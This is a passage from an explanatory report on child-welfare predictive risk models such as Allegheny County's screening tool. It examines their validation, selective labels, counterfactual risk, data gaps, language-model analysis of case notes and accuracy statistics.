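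The article shows that the score carries some information about physical harm, but not how much of the score reflects harm and how much reflects the agency's habits. AUT's *algorithm sensitive to child injury risk*, the announcement from Vaithianathan's university, therefore went too far in presenting the article as "settling a longstanding debate" about removal as a proxy. Even in the highest-risk group, only about 2 in 1,000 had a hospital visit for an abuse injury. Most referrals on the GPS track concern neglect and related worries, which often leave no injury for a hospital to record.

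### Checks outside Pittsburgh

Grimon and Mills did a similar check in Colorado with statewide hospital records that the developers had never had. They combined six measures into an index of harm: high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to substance abuse or exposure, intentional injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. Among children in the trial's control group, whose scores the screeners could not see, those with higher scores had more harm on this index. The pattern was similar across groups defined by race and ethnicity, sex and income.

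Using the control group is a strength, because the scores couldn't have changed how screeners treated these families. The range of measures also helps, since avoidable emergency visits may reflect neglect that an injury count would miss. But they may also reflect poor access to ordinary medical care. The check also provides little evidence about Black children, because the whole trial included only 170.

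The same records allow a more direct test of removal as a proxy for harm. Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the harm index than children who did not. The difference is clear, but the two groups still overlap a great deal.

Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* describes a comparable project in San Diego County, in which researchers found that scores from a California risk model were related to maltreatment injuries but not to other medical visits.

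### Deaths and near-deaths

Deaths are the least ambiguous outcome but the hardest to study, because they are rare. Between April 2010 and February 2015, Allegheny County received referrals about 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days later. Screeners had screened out 10 of these children. The developers could calculate a Version 1 removal score for 18 of the 21, and half of those 18 scored 15 or higher. About 30 percent would be expected to score that high if the score were unrelated to these events. The difference is in the right direction, but 18 children are too few to estimate its size with much precision.

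The developers also fitted a regression for Version 1, in which an increase of ten percentage points in a child's predicted chance of removal was associated with a 50 percent higher chance of a death or near-death. But some of the 127 children included were not reported until after the event, so the analysis was not a test of prediction.

The Version 2 analysis corrected this by counting only events more than 50 days after the referral. Each additional point on the 20-point scale was associated with 0.074 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 (confidence interval 0.040 to 0.108). If the increase were constant, the difference between scores of 1 and 20 would be about 1.4 per 1,000. With ordinary logistic regression, which was clearly worse than LASSO at predicting removal, the increase per point was 0.061. The two figures could not be distinguished statistically, so it is unclear whether a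 model that predicts removal better also predicts deaths better.

### What an investigation hides

Outside records can show whether high scores go with harm, but the model is still trained on the agency's past decisions. A removal almost always requires an investigation, so the data contain removals almost only among families that screeners chose to investigate. This problem is called selective labels. Banks have it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected for loans would have repaid. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, identify the problem in Allegheny's data. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that it also affects confirmed findings and offers of services, so choosing another outcome from the agency's files would not solve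 it.

Of the children whom the county's screeners referred for investigation from 2010 to 2014, 13 percent were placed outside the home within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out. Screeners may have chosen the children in greater danger, or investigations may have led to removals that would not otherwise have happened. Both are probably true, and the records alone can't show how much of the difference each explains.

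Version 2 partly avoids the problem because it is trained only on screened-in child-referrals. But this excludes more than two-fifths of the data, and the remaining child-referrals are not typical. Suppose screeners investigated teenagers with thin records only when the caller described something alarming. Removals might then be fairly common among these teenagers in the training data. The model receives the category of the allegation but not the caller's words, so it could overestimate the risk for a similar teenager after a much milder call.

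De-Arteaga and her co-authors propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to fill some of the gaps. If nearly every screener would screen out a certain kind of referral, their agreement is some evidence that the risk is low. The method depends on the experts being right when they agree, because the model will learn any mistake they share.

An investigation can also change the outcome that the model predicts. It might lead to drug treatment that makes a removal unnecessary, or uncover a problem that leads to one. The Version 1 report contrasts this with models of hospital readmission, whose developers can study patients who received no further care after discharge. To produce equivalent data for child protection, an agency would have to take no action for two years after every referral, regardless of the allegation.

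### The risk if nobody investigates

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) argue that a tool should estimate the risk under a stated decision. For a screener, the natural choice is the risk if the agency does not investigate. They call this risk counterfactual because, for any family the agency did investigate, it describes a situation that never occurred.

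In the study's notation, *X* is everything on record about a referral. *T* is 1 if the agency screens the referral in and 0 if it screens it out. *Y* is 1 if the bad outcome follows, which in this study means another referral within six months. Each family has two possible outcomes, *Y*⁰ if the agency screens the referral out and *Y*¹ if it screens it in, but the records show only one. An ordinary model estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance of the outcome given the records and under the agency's past screening practice. A counterfactual model estimates P(*Y*⁰ = 1 | *X*).

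The two can rank families in opposite orders. In an invented example, an agency receives 100 referrals about a parent's drug addiction and 100 that come from custody disputes. An investigation usually gets the addicted parent into treatment but makes no difference to a custody dispute.

| | Addiction | Custody dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 80 | 20 |
| Re-referred after a screen-in | 12 (15 percent) | 6 (30 percent) |
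| Screened out | 20 | 80 |
| Re-referred after a screen-out | 12 (60 percent) | 24 (30 percent) |
| Re-referred overall | 24 (24 percent) | 30 (30 percent) |

An ordinary model trained on the bottom row rates the custody disputes as riskier, while a counterfactual model trained on the screened-out referrals rates the addiction cases as twice as risky. If the agency followed the ordinary model, it would stop investigating the families it had been helping most.

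Learning from the screened-out referrals is valid only if P(*Y*⁰ = 1 | *X*) equals P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *T* = 0), which requires three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision the agency took, and investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable in child protection.
- **Exchangeability.** The records include everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the outcome. Suppose that screeners screened out the 20 addiction cases because the callers mentioned a sober grandmother in the home, which no database recorded. The 60 percent would then be too low for the other 80 families.
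- **Positivity.** Every kind of referral has some chance of a screen-out. Pennsylvania's CPS referrals fail this test because counties must investigate them all. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases in which the decision is almost certain, since screeners don't need a score for those.

Exchangeability is the most doubtful of the three assumptions, and no test can confirm it. Coston and colleagues think it may hold because their data include the types of allegation and the workers' ratings of risk and danger. But screeners also respond to details of a call that the ratings don't capture.

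Testing a counterfactual model is difficult too, because *Y*⁰ is missing for every family that the agency investigated. Coston and colleagues use a method called doubly robust estimation. For the average risk without an investigation, the estimate is:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ s(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ) ÷ (1 − π(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − s(Xᵢ)) ]

Here *s* is the risk a model predicts if there is no investigation, and π is the estimated chance that the agency screens the referral in. The formula starts with the prediction for every family. It then corrects the total using the prediction errors for screened-out families, with more weight on errors for the kinds of referral that are rarely screened out.

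Suppose a model wrongly predicts a risk of 50 percent for the addiction cases. The agency screened out 20 percent of them, so each screened-out family's error counts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 times. The 12 screened-out families with a re-referral each contribute 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3. The 8 without one each contribute 0.5 − 5 × 0.5 = −2, and the 80 investigated families contribute 0.5 each. The total is 36 − 16 + 40 = 60. Divided by 100, this gives 60 percent, the correct figure, despite the model's error. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either of the two estimates, *s* or π, is right.

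Coston and colleagues applied this approach to more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny's hotline. The ordinary model looked better when they measured both models against the recorded outcomes. The doubly robust test showed instead that the counterfactual model ranked the calls better and was well calibrated, while the ordinary model underestimated the risk, particularly for families that the agency had investigated.

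They then checked both models against what caseworkers later did. If each model flagged half of all calls, roughly the county's screen-in rate, the counterfactual model would catch 73 percent of the cases that ended in removal, and the ordinary model slightly more than 50 percent, hardly better than choosing calls at random. This supports their argument, but the check assumes that caseworkers removed the right children, and that assumption is what critics question when they object to using removal as an outcome.

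Version 2 of the AFST estimates the risk of removal if the agency does investigate, so the results don't mean that it makes the same error as the ordinary model. The re-referral model in Version 1 was closer to what Coston and colleagues recommend, since it estimated what would follow a screen-out. When the county dropped that model, it gave up the more relevant question in exchange for a more meaningful outcome, removal. Removal is hard to use for estimating the risk after a screen-out, because a screened-out child is unlikely to be removed unless somebody calls again and the agency investigates.

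Coston and colleagues also show that the effect of an investigation can distort the usual measures of accuracy. They give the example of a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without tutoring. If everyone who gets a tutor passes, the tutored students look like false positives, although the model was right about them. Similarly, if a child scores high and the investigation brings help that prevents a removal, the standard calculation counts the high score as a mistake.

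### When scores influence later data

Once screeners use a score, it can affect the records used to calculate later scores. Suppose two families live in similar conditions, but one scores 18 and the other 17. Under the high-risk protocol, an investigator visits the first family and opens a case. The screener rules out an investigation of the second. If someone reports both families again a year later, only the first will have a recent case opening on record. Version 2 includes case openings among its variables, so the gap between the scores may have grown even though conditions in the two homes have not changed.

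Using the score can also change the data that later models are trained on. Versions 1 and 2 avoided this because their training data ended before the AFST went into use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners then investigated more of the highest-scoring referrals and fewer of the lowest-scoring ones. Any model trained on data from those years learns partly from decisions that an earlier score influenced.

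This does not necessarily make high scores keep rising. Investigators do not see the score, so it can't directly influence their decision to seek a removal. And if the additional investigations of high-scoring families find little wrong, the removal rate among those families will fall, and a retrained model should lower their scores. A model that underestimates the risk for some kind of family is harder to correct, because the agency investigates fewer of those families and so has fewer chances to discover the mistake.

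Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill compared the problem with police stops in an ethical analysis they wrote for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services before the county introduced the tool. If officers stop young Black men more often because of bias, they will find more offences among them, and a model trained on those records will recommend still more stops. Dare and Gambrill argued that the AFST is different because a high score leads to a home visit, which is meant to establish the family's actual risk and offer help.

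Their argument is reasonable for a single referral. An investigator who visits can find that a high score was wrong and close the case. But the visit does not remove the earlier referrals from the family's record, and Version 2 counts referrals whether or not an investigator confirmed them. Visits also do nothing for a child whose score was too low to prompt one. Hospital records could identify some of those children, but according to AUT the link between Allegheny's referrals and the hospital's data was a one-off.

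## What is missing or wrong in the records the models use?

The records behind a score are created when a family comes into contact with a public body, for example when a teacher reports the parents or a county clinic treats the father's addiction. Families who deal with the same troubles through a private therapist or help from relatives leave far fewer records, a problem called coverage bias. In Allegheny County, the behavioural-health data come from public agencies, so they probably omit private treatment, as the ACLU points out.

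The version of the AFST that the ACLU audited used records of county-funded behavioural-health care but not of care covered by private insurance. Suppose that two mothers have equally severe depression, and that a caller names each of them as the alleged perpetrator in a neglect referral. One goes to a county-funded clinic, and the other sees a therapist through her employer's insurance. Only the first has a behavioural-health history in the data, and the second has the same blank history as a mother who has never been ill. This difference raised the scores of otherwise identical records by up to three points. If the second mother's child scores 16, the first mother's child could score 19 and fall under the high-risk protocol.

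This can happen even if the illness matters equally in both homes. Suppose 20 percent of children whose parent has the illness are removed, compared with 10 percent of other children. Of 100 parents with no treatment on record, suppose 10 are being treated privately. Removals follow for 2 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, so the model assigns a risk of 11 percent to everyone without a record. It correctly assigns 20 percent to the mother at the county clinic, but only 11 percent to the mother treated privately, whose true risk is also 20 percent. Private patients may also have money that protects their children in other ways, which would narrow this gap, but the treatment data don't record that either.

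Most families referred to Allegheny's hotline already have some public record. In data from 2010 to 2014, the ACLU found that 97 percent of referrals involving a Black household member and 80 percent of other referrals had a flag for past eligibility for public benefits. Families with no such record are therefore a minority and are probably better off.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that Version 1 used no school records because the county had agreements with only some school districts. The developers did include behavioural-health records, which are also incomplete, though their gaps follow income rather than district boundaries. When the ACLU retrained the model without these records, the AUC hardly changed, so the county would apparently lose little accuracy by dropping them.

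Birth records, which Version 2 added, cover rich and poor families more evenly. Other sources cover only the county. The jail variables, for example, count only time in the Allegheny County Jail, so they omit the six months a father spent in a neighbouring county's jail.

### Families with no history

In the Colorado trial, 29 percent of the children came from families with no earlier child-welfare history, according to Grimon and Mills. Most of the model's predictive power comes from such history, so it has little useful information about these children. Their scores still vary somewhat, because the model can also use ages, other demographic details and any case-management records from social services. But it does not use the current allegation, so two babies with equally empty records will score about the same even if one caller reports a messy kitchen and the other a broken arm.

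When a child has little or no recorded history, a low score reflects that children with similar records were seldom removed from their homes. Some of these families have never given anyone cause for concern. Others may have recently moved from another state, or their children may rarely meet mandated reporters, who made three-quarters of the referrals in the trial county.

Allegheny gives no score if it has only demographic details, while the Colorado developers supplied scores for all incoming referrals. Without a score, a screener can see that information is lacking, but a low score based on little information may reassure them. Allegheny can also learn more through field screens, which are visits a worker makes before the county decides whether to investigate. When it introduced the AFST, the county revised its rules on these visits, which now cover referrals involving children aged three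 or younger, children schooled at home or online, and families with a fourth referral in two years but no investigation. Screeners can also request a visit whenever they want more information.

### Errors in the records

The AFST uses zero for missing data, but zero often also stands for a known value. Version 2, for example, gives weight to four variables for the father's age when the child was born: 18 to 19, 20 to 24, 25 to 29, and 40 or older. A father who was 35 has a zero on all four, and so does a father whose age is missing from the birth record. A marker for missing information about the father's education also has a weight, and may help to separate the two. But the marker adds the same amount whether the mother withheld the father's details because he was violent or a clerk forgot to enter them.

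Gaps in the records also make the tools harder to check. In the Colorado trial, the records lacked the ethnicity of 34 percent of the children. This doesn't affect the scores, because the model doesn't use ethnicity, but it limits how well anyone can compare results between ethnic groups.

Some source databases are unreliable. The ACLU reports that Colorado's public-benefits database, which supplies data to a similar tool there, has had systematic errors for decades. Other entries are correct but easy to misinterpret. The AFST's jail variables count time in the county jail whatever the charge, so a parent whose case was dropped can have the same entry as one who was convicted. Screeners and families are the people most likely to spot a mistake, but they rarely have the chance, because screeners don't see the exact values behind a score and many families don't know that the county uses one.

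Software must also work out which entries in different databases belong to the same person. Names change at marriage, clerks misspell them, and two people can share a name and a date of birth. Probabilistic linkage compares several such details and estimates the chance that two entries match. Matching errors could add another woman's jail record to a mother's file or leave out her own.

To evaluate the tool, Grimon and Mills linked children to hospital records by full name, date of birth and gender. The match probability was at least 95 percent for nearly all the children. At exactly 95 percent, one link in twenty would be wrong, though many links were presumably more certain. These links were not used to calculate scores, so the one-in-twenty figure is not an error rate for the model's inputs.

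According to Allegheny County DHS, Version 2 also gives weight to whether a child had an identification number in the county's system before the referral. If staff failed to recognise a child and created a second number, the child would look new to the county, and the history stored under the first number might not be linked to the second.

### Who counts as part of the family

Even with perfect matching, somebody has to decide whose records to include. The AFST uses the people named on the referral. A caller might name the mother's former boyfriend, who has moved out, and not know about the man who has since moved in. The score would then reflect the former boyfriend's jail record but not the new man's. Grimon and Mills describe tracking unstable households as an unresolved problem. They randomly assigned mothers to the two arms of the trial so that a family would stay in the same arm if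 it was reported again.

People's roles on a referral also affect how their records are counted. Version 2 has separate variables for parents and alleged perpetrators, and one person can be both. The model may therefore count a mother's jail history twice if she is accused of neglect, but only once if her partner is accused instead.

The "alleged victim" label causes a similar problem. Frontline staff called it somewhat arbitrary, yet Version 2 uses it as an input. One variable records whether the child being scored is an "alleged victim child" or a "child", and others separate the records of additional victims from those of additional children. Two siblings in the same home can therefore get different scores partly because of how a worker filled in a form.

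### Records that the law erases

Pennsylvania law requires counties to erase records of CPS referrals, which allege abuse, after a period that depends on the investigator's findings and whether the family has an open case. CPS referrals made up between 10 and 20 percent of Allegheny's referrals each year. The Version 1 data were more complete for the later years. A family with an old abuse referral may appear to have none, while a less serious GPS referral from the same year remains on file.

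This gap has a purpose, because it stops an unproven accusation from following a parent for life. But the AFST does not apply the same principle to other records. A parent's juvenile probation counts however long ago it ended. (Data sources also change after developers build a model, and live data feeds can fail, which affects the stability of the scores.)

### What fixed fields leave out

Databases have no field for much of what a screener hears. Many predictive tools use some information available at the time of the report, according to FREOPP, a think tank. Version 2, for example, receives the allegation's category, such as "caregiver substance abuse". That category could cover both a father who smokes cannabis after the children are asleep and one whom a neighbour found unconscious beside a toddler.

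Changes in a family's circumstances are also hard to see in the records. For behavioural health, Version 2 uses whether a person has ever received a service and how many days have passed since the last one. A mother who completed treatment has the same values for these variables as one who quit on the same day. The model includes little about family strengths. It uses whether the mother was married and what education she had when the child was born, but not, for example, whether an aunt picks up the children every afternoon.

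Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes*, looked for these missing circumstances in caseworkers' notes from a Midwestern agency. They found that risks and protective factors changed over the life of a case, and that the child-welfare system itself added strain, for example through heavy surveillance of parents. They concluded that no estimate made at a single moment gives a complete picture of a family. A hotline score informs one decision on one day, so it doesn't need to be complete, but the finding is a good reason to doubt a score when the caller describes a recent change.

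When an agency turns workers' impressions into numbers, the numbers can lose or distort what the workers observed. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared two records of the same families in Washington State. One was the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form on which the worker rates risk factors from 0 to 5. The other was the worker's own case notes, which earlier researchers had coded for 2,000 cases. The form recorded no risk in 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 27.2 percent of cases where they described economic hardship. Conversely, it recorded at least moderate risk in 45 percent of cases where the notes indicated no problem with the child's ability to protect itself.

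These percentages are not error rates, because neither record can be assumed correct. A worker might rate sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, then write that the child is now safe because the mother has acted. More worryingly, of the factors that raised the overall risk rating, the parent's cooperation with the agency had the largest effect per one-point change. The cooperation rating reflects the worker's impression of how the parent responded, and a frightened parent may respond badly without being dangerous. The AFST avoids such ratings, but similar impressions may influence the removals it is trained to predict.

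### Do case notes predict better?

Case notes might improve the predictions because they can hold information that fixed fields lose. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) tested this for a decision made much later than screening. It used cases from a Midwestern agency that worked with families after a worker had confirmed maltreatment, and tried to predict whether the children would be reunited with their birth parents when the service ended. More than 80 percent of cases ended in reunification.

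The study had case notes for 277 families, averaging about 3,300 words per family after cleaning. Software sorted the words into 19 topics, and a classifier used the mix of topics to predict the result. Other classifiers used either parents' answers to a questionnaire about parenting attitudes or caseworkers' ratings of how the family was functioning. The table shows the random-forest versions. The counts are reconstructed from the published percentages and the size of the test sets.

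| Information used | Families tested | Accuracy | Non-reunifications found | Reunifications misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' questionnaire | 44 | 86.4% | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 1 of 38 |
| Caseworkers' ratings | 67 | 80.6% | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 3 of 56 |
| Case notes | 84 | 70.2% | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 16 of 70 |

The questionnaire classifier was correct for 86.4 percent of families because it predicted reunification for almost all of them. Another type of classifier, given the same questionnaire, had the same accuracy by predicting reunification for every family.

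The classifier using only the notes found more of the rare outcomes but also produced more false alarms. Of the 21 families it flagged, 5 (24 percent) were not reunited, compared with 17 percent of all the families tested. This improvement is small and, with only 14 non-reunifications, could easily be due to chance. Adding either set of ratings to the notes removed most or all of the gain.

Moon and colleagues argue that agencies should stop trying to predict outcomes from such data and use notes to understand how cases develop. The study is too small to support such a broad conclusion. Only 145 of the 277 families had questionnaire scores. Some parents had none because they refused, were in jail or could not be found, so the families without scores were probably not typical. The results also can't show how well a score works at the hotline, where the decision, the families and the available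 information are different.

### What language models find in case notes

Counting topics is a crude way to analyze text. A large language model, the kind of software behind current chatbots, can use context to answer a specific question about a document. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent studies have used such models to detect substance-related problems, domestic violence and firearms in child-welfare narratives. In earlier work, Perron's group reported an F1 score of 89 to 95 percent for substance-related problems. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, so a model can't get a high score by flagging everybody or nobody.

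Questions of judgement are harder for models. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessment tasks*, Stoll, Jud and colleagues (2026) used models to judge from case reports whether parents were cooperating with the agency. The best result was 89 percent accuracy overall, 93 percent for mothers and 85 percent for fathers. An agency that relied on these judgements would be wrong about fathers roughly twice as often as about mothers. Even a model that interprets a report correctly only recovers what the worker wrote, so if the worker mistook a parent's fear for hostility, the model's output will repeat the mistake.

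*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at a Canadian agency of how a language model performs as cases become more complicated. The researchers ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on local computers, which kept the notes private. The model classified 6,031 notes from 100 cases by whether each showed work towards a goal in the family's service plan, such as attending counselling. One researcher read the same notes and consulted agency staff about the doubtful ones.

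They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of notes on which the model and the researcher agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. In the shortest cases, pₒ was 80.4 percent. The published kappa of 0.60 implies that pₑ was about 50.5 percent, since (0.804 − 0.505) ÷ 0.495 is about 0.60. Kappa fell to 0.40 in cases lasting 233 to 387 days and was 0.47 in the longest cases. Most of the decline came from false positives. The model wrongly marked 27 percent of irrelevant notes as relevant in the shortest cases and 47 percent in the 233-to-387-day group. It missed 13 to 15 percent of relevant notes across all case lengths.

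Some of the mistakes had technical causes. The researchers removed names to protect privacy, so the model could not tell whether the right parent had attended an appointment. It also did not understand a hospital's acronym or "Form 1", a term that local staff would connect with mental-health care. Stronger models and better instructions should reduce such errors, and the model used, Llama 3.1, is well behind current systems. Other disagreements had no clear answer. One plan called for a mediator to settle a custody dispute, but the parents' conflict forced the caseworker into that role. Whether this counted as progress depended on what the caseworker's job was taken to include.

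Text can also carry bias into a model. *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (2021) describes how language models can absorb and amplify prejudices in their training documents, and how people who label examples can introduce racial bias if they see too little context. Case notes are another source of bias, because a worker chooses what to write down and how to describe it, and the family has no equivalent record. Saxena, Moon and colleagues warned against using notes to predict maltreatment partly for this reason. However, the 2024 reunification study cites work by Field and colleagues which found that adding text to administrative data might reduce racial disparities in predictions of removal.

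These tests used documents that workers wrote after a family had entered the system. At the hotline, a language model could summarise old notes on a family the agency already knew, including details missing from the fixed fields. For a family with no history, it would have only the hotline worker's account of the call.

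## How accurate are the scores?

Predictive risk models rank families much better than chance, but they are often wrong about individual families. About 76% of the time, Version 2 of the AFST gives a randomly chosen child who was removed within two years of a referral a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. But of the referrals that Allegheny County investigated and the tool's high-risk rule flagged, just over half did not lead to a removal. The rule also missed almost half of the referrals that did lead to a removal.

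### Why the published AUCs differ

| Model | AUC for removal within two years |
|---|---|
| AFST Version 1 | 0.77 to 0.78 (overstated) |
| AFST Version 2 | 0.76 |
| AFST, according to an internal county report of 2019 | 0.72 |
| Colorado trial county | 0.76 |

The figure for Version 1 was too high because some siblings were split between the training and test data. Suppose two sisters went into foster care, and their mother had an unusual combination of jail and clinic records. If the older sister was in the training data, fitting could give weight to that combination, and the model would then score the younger sister correctly in the test. It would not have that advantage with a new family.

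Allegheny County DHS acknowledged the error and said it had inflated the published AUC but had not made the tool any worse. Version 2's AUC is one to two points lower, but the variables and the fitting method changed at the same time, so that difference does not measure the inflation.

The 0.72 comes from Grimon and Mills, who cite the internal report but do not explain why it differs from the 0.76 that the county published the same year. The lower figure may come from more recent referrals, a wider range of referrals or another version of the tool. The discrepancy affects their claim that the Colorado model ranked children slightly better than Allegheny's, because the two models tie if the published 0.76 is right.

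Small differences between AUCs from different places mean little, because the AUC depends on which cases are in the test. If a county added to its test thousands of referrals about families with almost no history, very few of which led to a removal, the AUC would rise without any change to the model, because those cases are easy to rank below the rest. Version 2's test probably had a smaller share of these easy cases than the hotline typically receives, because it included only referrals that the county had investigated.

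*The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) reports a similar AUC, 0.73, for an Oregon model built for a later decision, whether to return a child from foster care to the parents. Among the children who went home, 51 percent of those in the highest-risk group later came back into care, compared with 7 percent of those in the lowest-risk group. The AUC seems moderate given this large difference because it averages over all pairs of children, including many in the middle of the range whose risks are nearly equal.

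### Do more complex methods help?

For Version 2, the developers compared four methods on the same test data. The last three columns show how each method would have performed under the high-risk rule, with results counted by referral rather than by child.

| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Referrals flagged | Flags followed by a removal | Share of removals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
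| LASSO | 0.760 (0.748–0.772) | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 (0.752–0.775) | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 (0.747–0.770) | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.640 (0.627–0.654) | 23.4% | 35.4% | 39.3% |

LASSO, random forest and XGBoost are about equally accurate. The two tree-based methods would have caught slightly more of the removals, but partly because they flagged more referrals. They should have been clearly more accurate than LASSO if the county's records held many factors that strongly affect risk in combination, such as a parent's drug use that matters much more when there is a baby in the home.

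The poor result for ordinary logistic regression is harder to interpret. Version 1 was also a logistic regression and did far better, even allowing for the sibling error, because its developers had discarded most of the variables before the final fit. So the problem was fitting all 451 variables at once. But the training set contained about 5,900 removals, or 13 for every variable, and overfitting at that ratio would not normally lower the AUC by 12 points. Variables that duplicate one another may have made the fit unstable. The 0.640 is therefore a poor guide to how well a simple model with carefully chosen variables could perform.

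### What the high-risk rule gets right and wrong

The LASSO row translates into the following results for every 1,000 investigated referrals:

| | Removal within two years | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

Of the 238 flagged referrals, about 113 led to the removal of at least one child. The rule missed 98 of the 211 referrals that led to a removal. It flagged 125 of the 789 that did not, a false positive rate of about 16 percent. A removal followed 48 percent of flagged referrals and 13 percent of the others, so a flagged referral was 3.7 times as likely to lead to one.

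Some of the 125 investigations may have brought help that prevented a removal. The county might also have investigated some of the 98, because a screener can still screen in a referral that scores 16.

The county's text and table give slightly different figures for these results. According to the text, the rule flags 25 percent of referrals, around 43 percent of flagged referrals are followed by a removal, and these make up 55 percent of all removals. Per 1,000 referrals, that would mean about 108 correct flags and 142 wrong ones, with a false positive rate near 18 percent. The table is probably the better source. All four methods were tested on the same referrals, so their figures should all imply the same number of removals. Those in the table do, at 211 per 1,000, but those in the text imply about 195.

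A more important limitation is that all of these referrals had led to an investigation. Screeners use the tool on all GPS referrals, including the kind they used to screen out, which less often lead to removal. If removals followed 10 percent of referrals instead of 21 percent, and the rule kept the same sensitivity and false positive rate, only about 27 percent of its flags would be right. The sensitivity and false positive rate might also change, but the problem of selective labels made that impossible to check.

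The low-risk rule made few mistakes but applied to few families. In the same test data, it covered 41 referrals in every 1,000, and about 3 of those led to a removal. These figures are for the original rule, not the wider version the county adopted later in 2019.

### Why rare harms are harder to predict

The fall from 48 to 27 percent follows from a general formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

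The next table applies it to outcomes that differ in how common they are, keeping the high-risk rule's sensitivity at 53.7 percent and its false positive rate at 15.8 percent.

| Base rate | Positive predictive value | Wrong flags for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 21.1% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 27% | 2.6 |
| 2% | 6.5% | 14 |
| 0.05% | 0.17% | about 590 |

The last row is close to the situation for deaths and near-deaths. Allegheny County had 21 such cases from 2010 to 2015, and roughly 46,500 children were named in referrals over most of that period, which gives a base rate of about 0.05 percent. The developers never trained a model on deaths, so the row uses the sensitivity for predicting removals. Even if the rule caught every one of these children, only about 1 flag in 300 would be right if the false positive rate were still 16 percent. For half the flags to be right, the false positive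 rate would have to be about 0.05 percent.

Each extra point on Version 2's score is associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children. A group of 13,500 children who all scored 16 would therefore have about one more death or near-death than a group of the same size who all scored 15. A county can reasonably use this pattern to decide where to look more closely, but it can't realistically use it to identify which child will die.

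### Compared with judgement and point systems

An agency without a model still has to choose which families to investigate, so the errors above should be compared with those of the alternatives. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that before the AFST, screeners screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. Those risk levels come from the model's own scores, so every disagreement counts as the screener's error. Investigating a low-scoring toddler because the caller described a burn would count as a mistake even if the burn was real.

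A fairer test would select the same number of referrals by screeners' judgment and by the model's scores, then compare how many removals followed in each group. This test can't be run cleanly on old records, because an investigation itself makes a removal more likely.

Point systems are easier to compare with a model because they also sort families into risk levels. In 2016 the Children's Data Network at the University of Southern California began work on a trial model for California that used only child-protection records. The researchers compared it with the Structured Decision Making (SDM) family risk assessment, the actuarial instrument that California's workers already filled in. They took the 7 percent of children whom the model placed at highest risk and a group of equal size that the SDM tool rated highest. The county's review gives the results:

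| What followed | Model's highest-risk group | SDM's highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three further referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| Substantiated allegation of abuse | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The comparison is useful because the two groups were the same size, and a tool can usually raise its positive predictive value just by flagging fewer families. The equal sizes also mean that the model flagged about one and a half times as many of the children who entered foster care. However, the model's developers ran the comparison themselves, and such models are designed to predict outcomes like foster care. The SDM form may have served other purposes better.

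The result gives some support to the federal government's complaint that manual tools are inaccurate, though "minimally accurate" is too harsh for a tool when half of its highest-risk group entered foster care. Agencies often don't know how well their own forms work. According to the county's review, almost no manual tools have been validated locally, meaning checked against outcomes for the agency's own families. According to Saxena and colleagues, more than 30 states have adopted the Washington form on which workers' ratings often didn't match their own notes.

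### The English trials

The least favourable results come from England. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, spent 18 months with four local authorities, the councils responsible for child protection, and published its results in September 2020. Staff in each authority picked two outcomes to predict. Most concerned whether a case would escalate, for example whether a child would enter care within a year of an assessment. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) reports that the outcomes occurred in 2 to 17 percent of cases, and that seven of the eight occurred in 7 percent or less. The researchers decided in advance that a successful model would need an average precision above 0.65, and none of the 24 models they built achieved this.

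Average precision summarises the positive predictive value over the whole ranking. The calculation works down the list from the highest-scoring case. At each case in which the outcome occurred, it takes the share of cases so far that had the outcome, and it then averages those shares. If the outcome occurred only in the first and fourth cases on a list of ten, the shares are 1 and 2 ÷ 4, so the average precision is 0.75. Guessing gives an average precision near the base rate, which here could be as low as 0.02, but an AUC of 0.5 however rare the outcome is.

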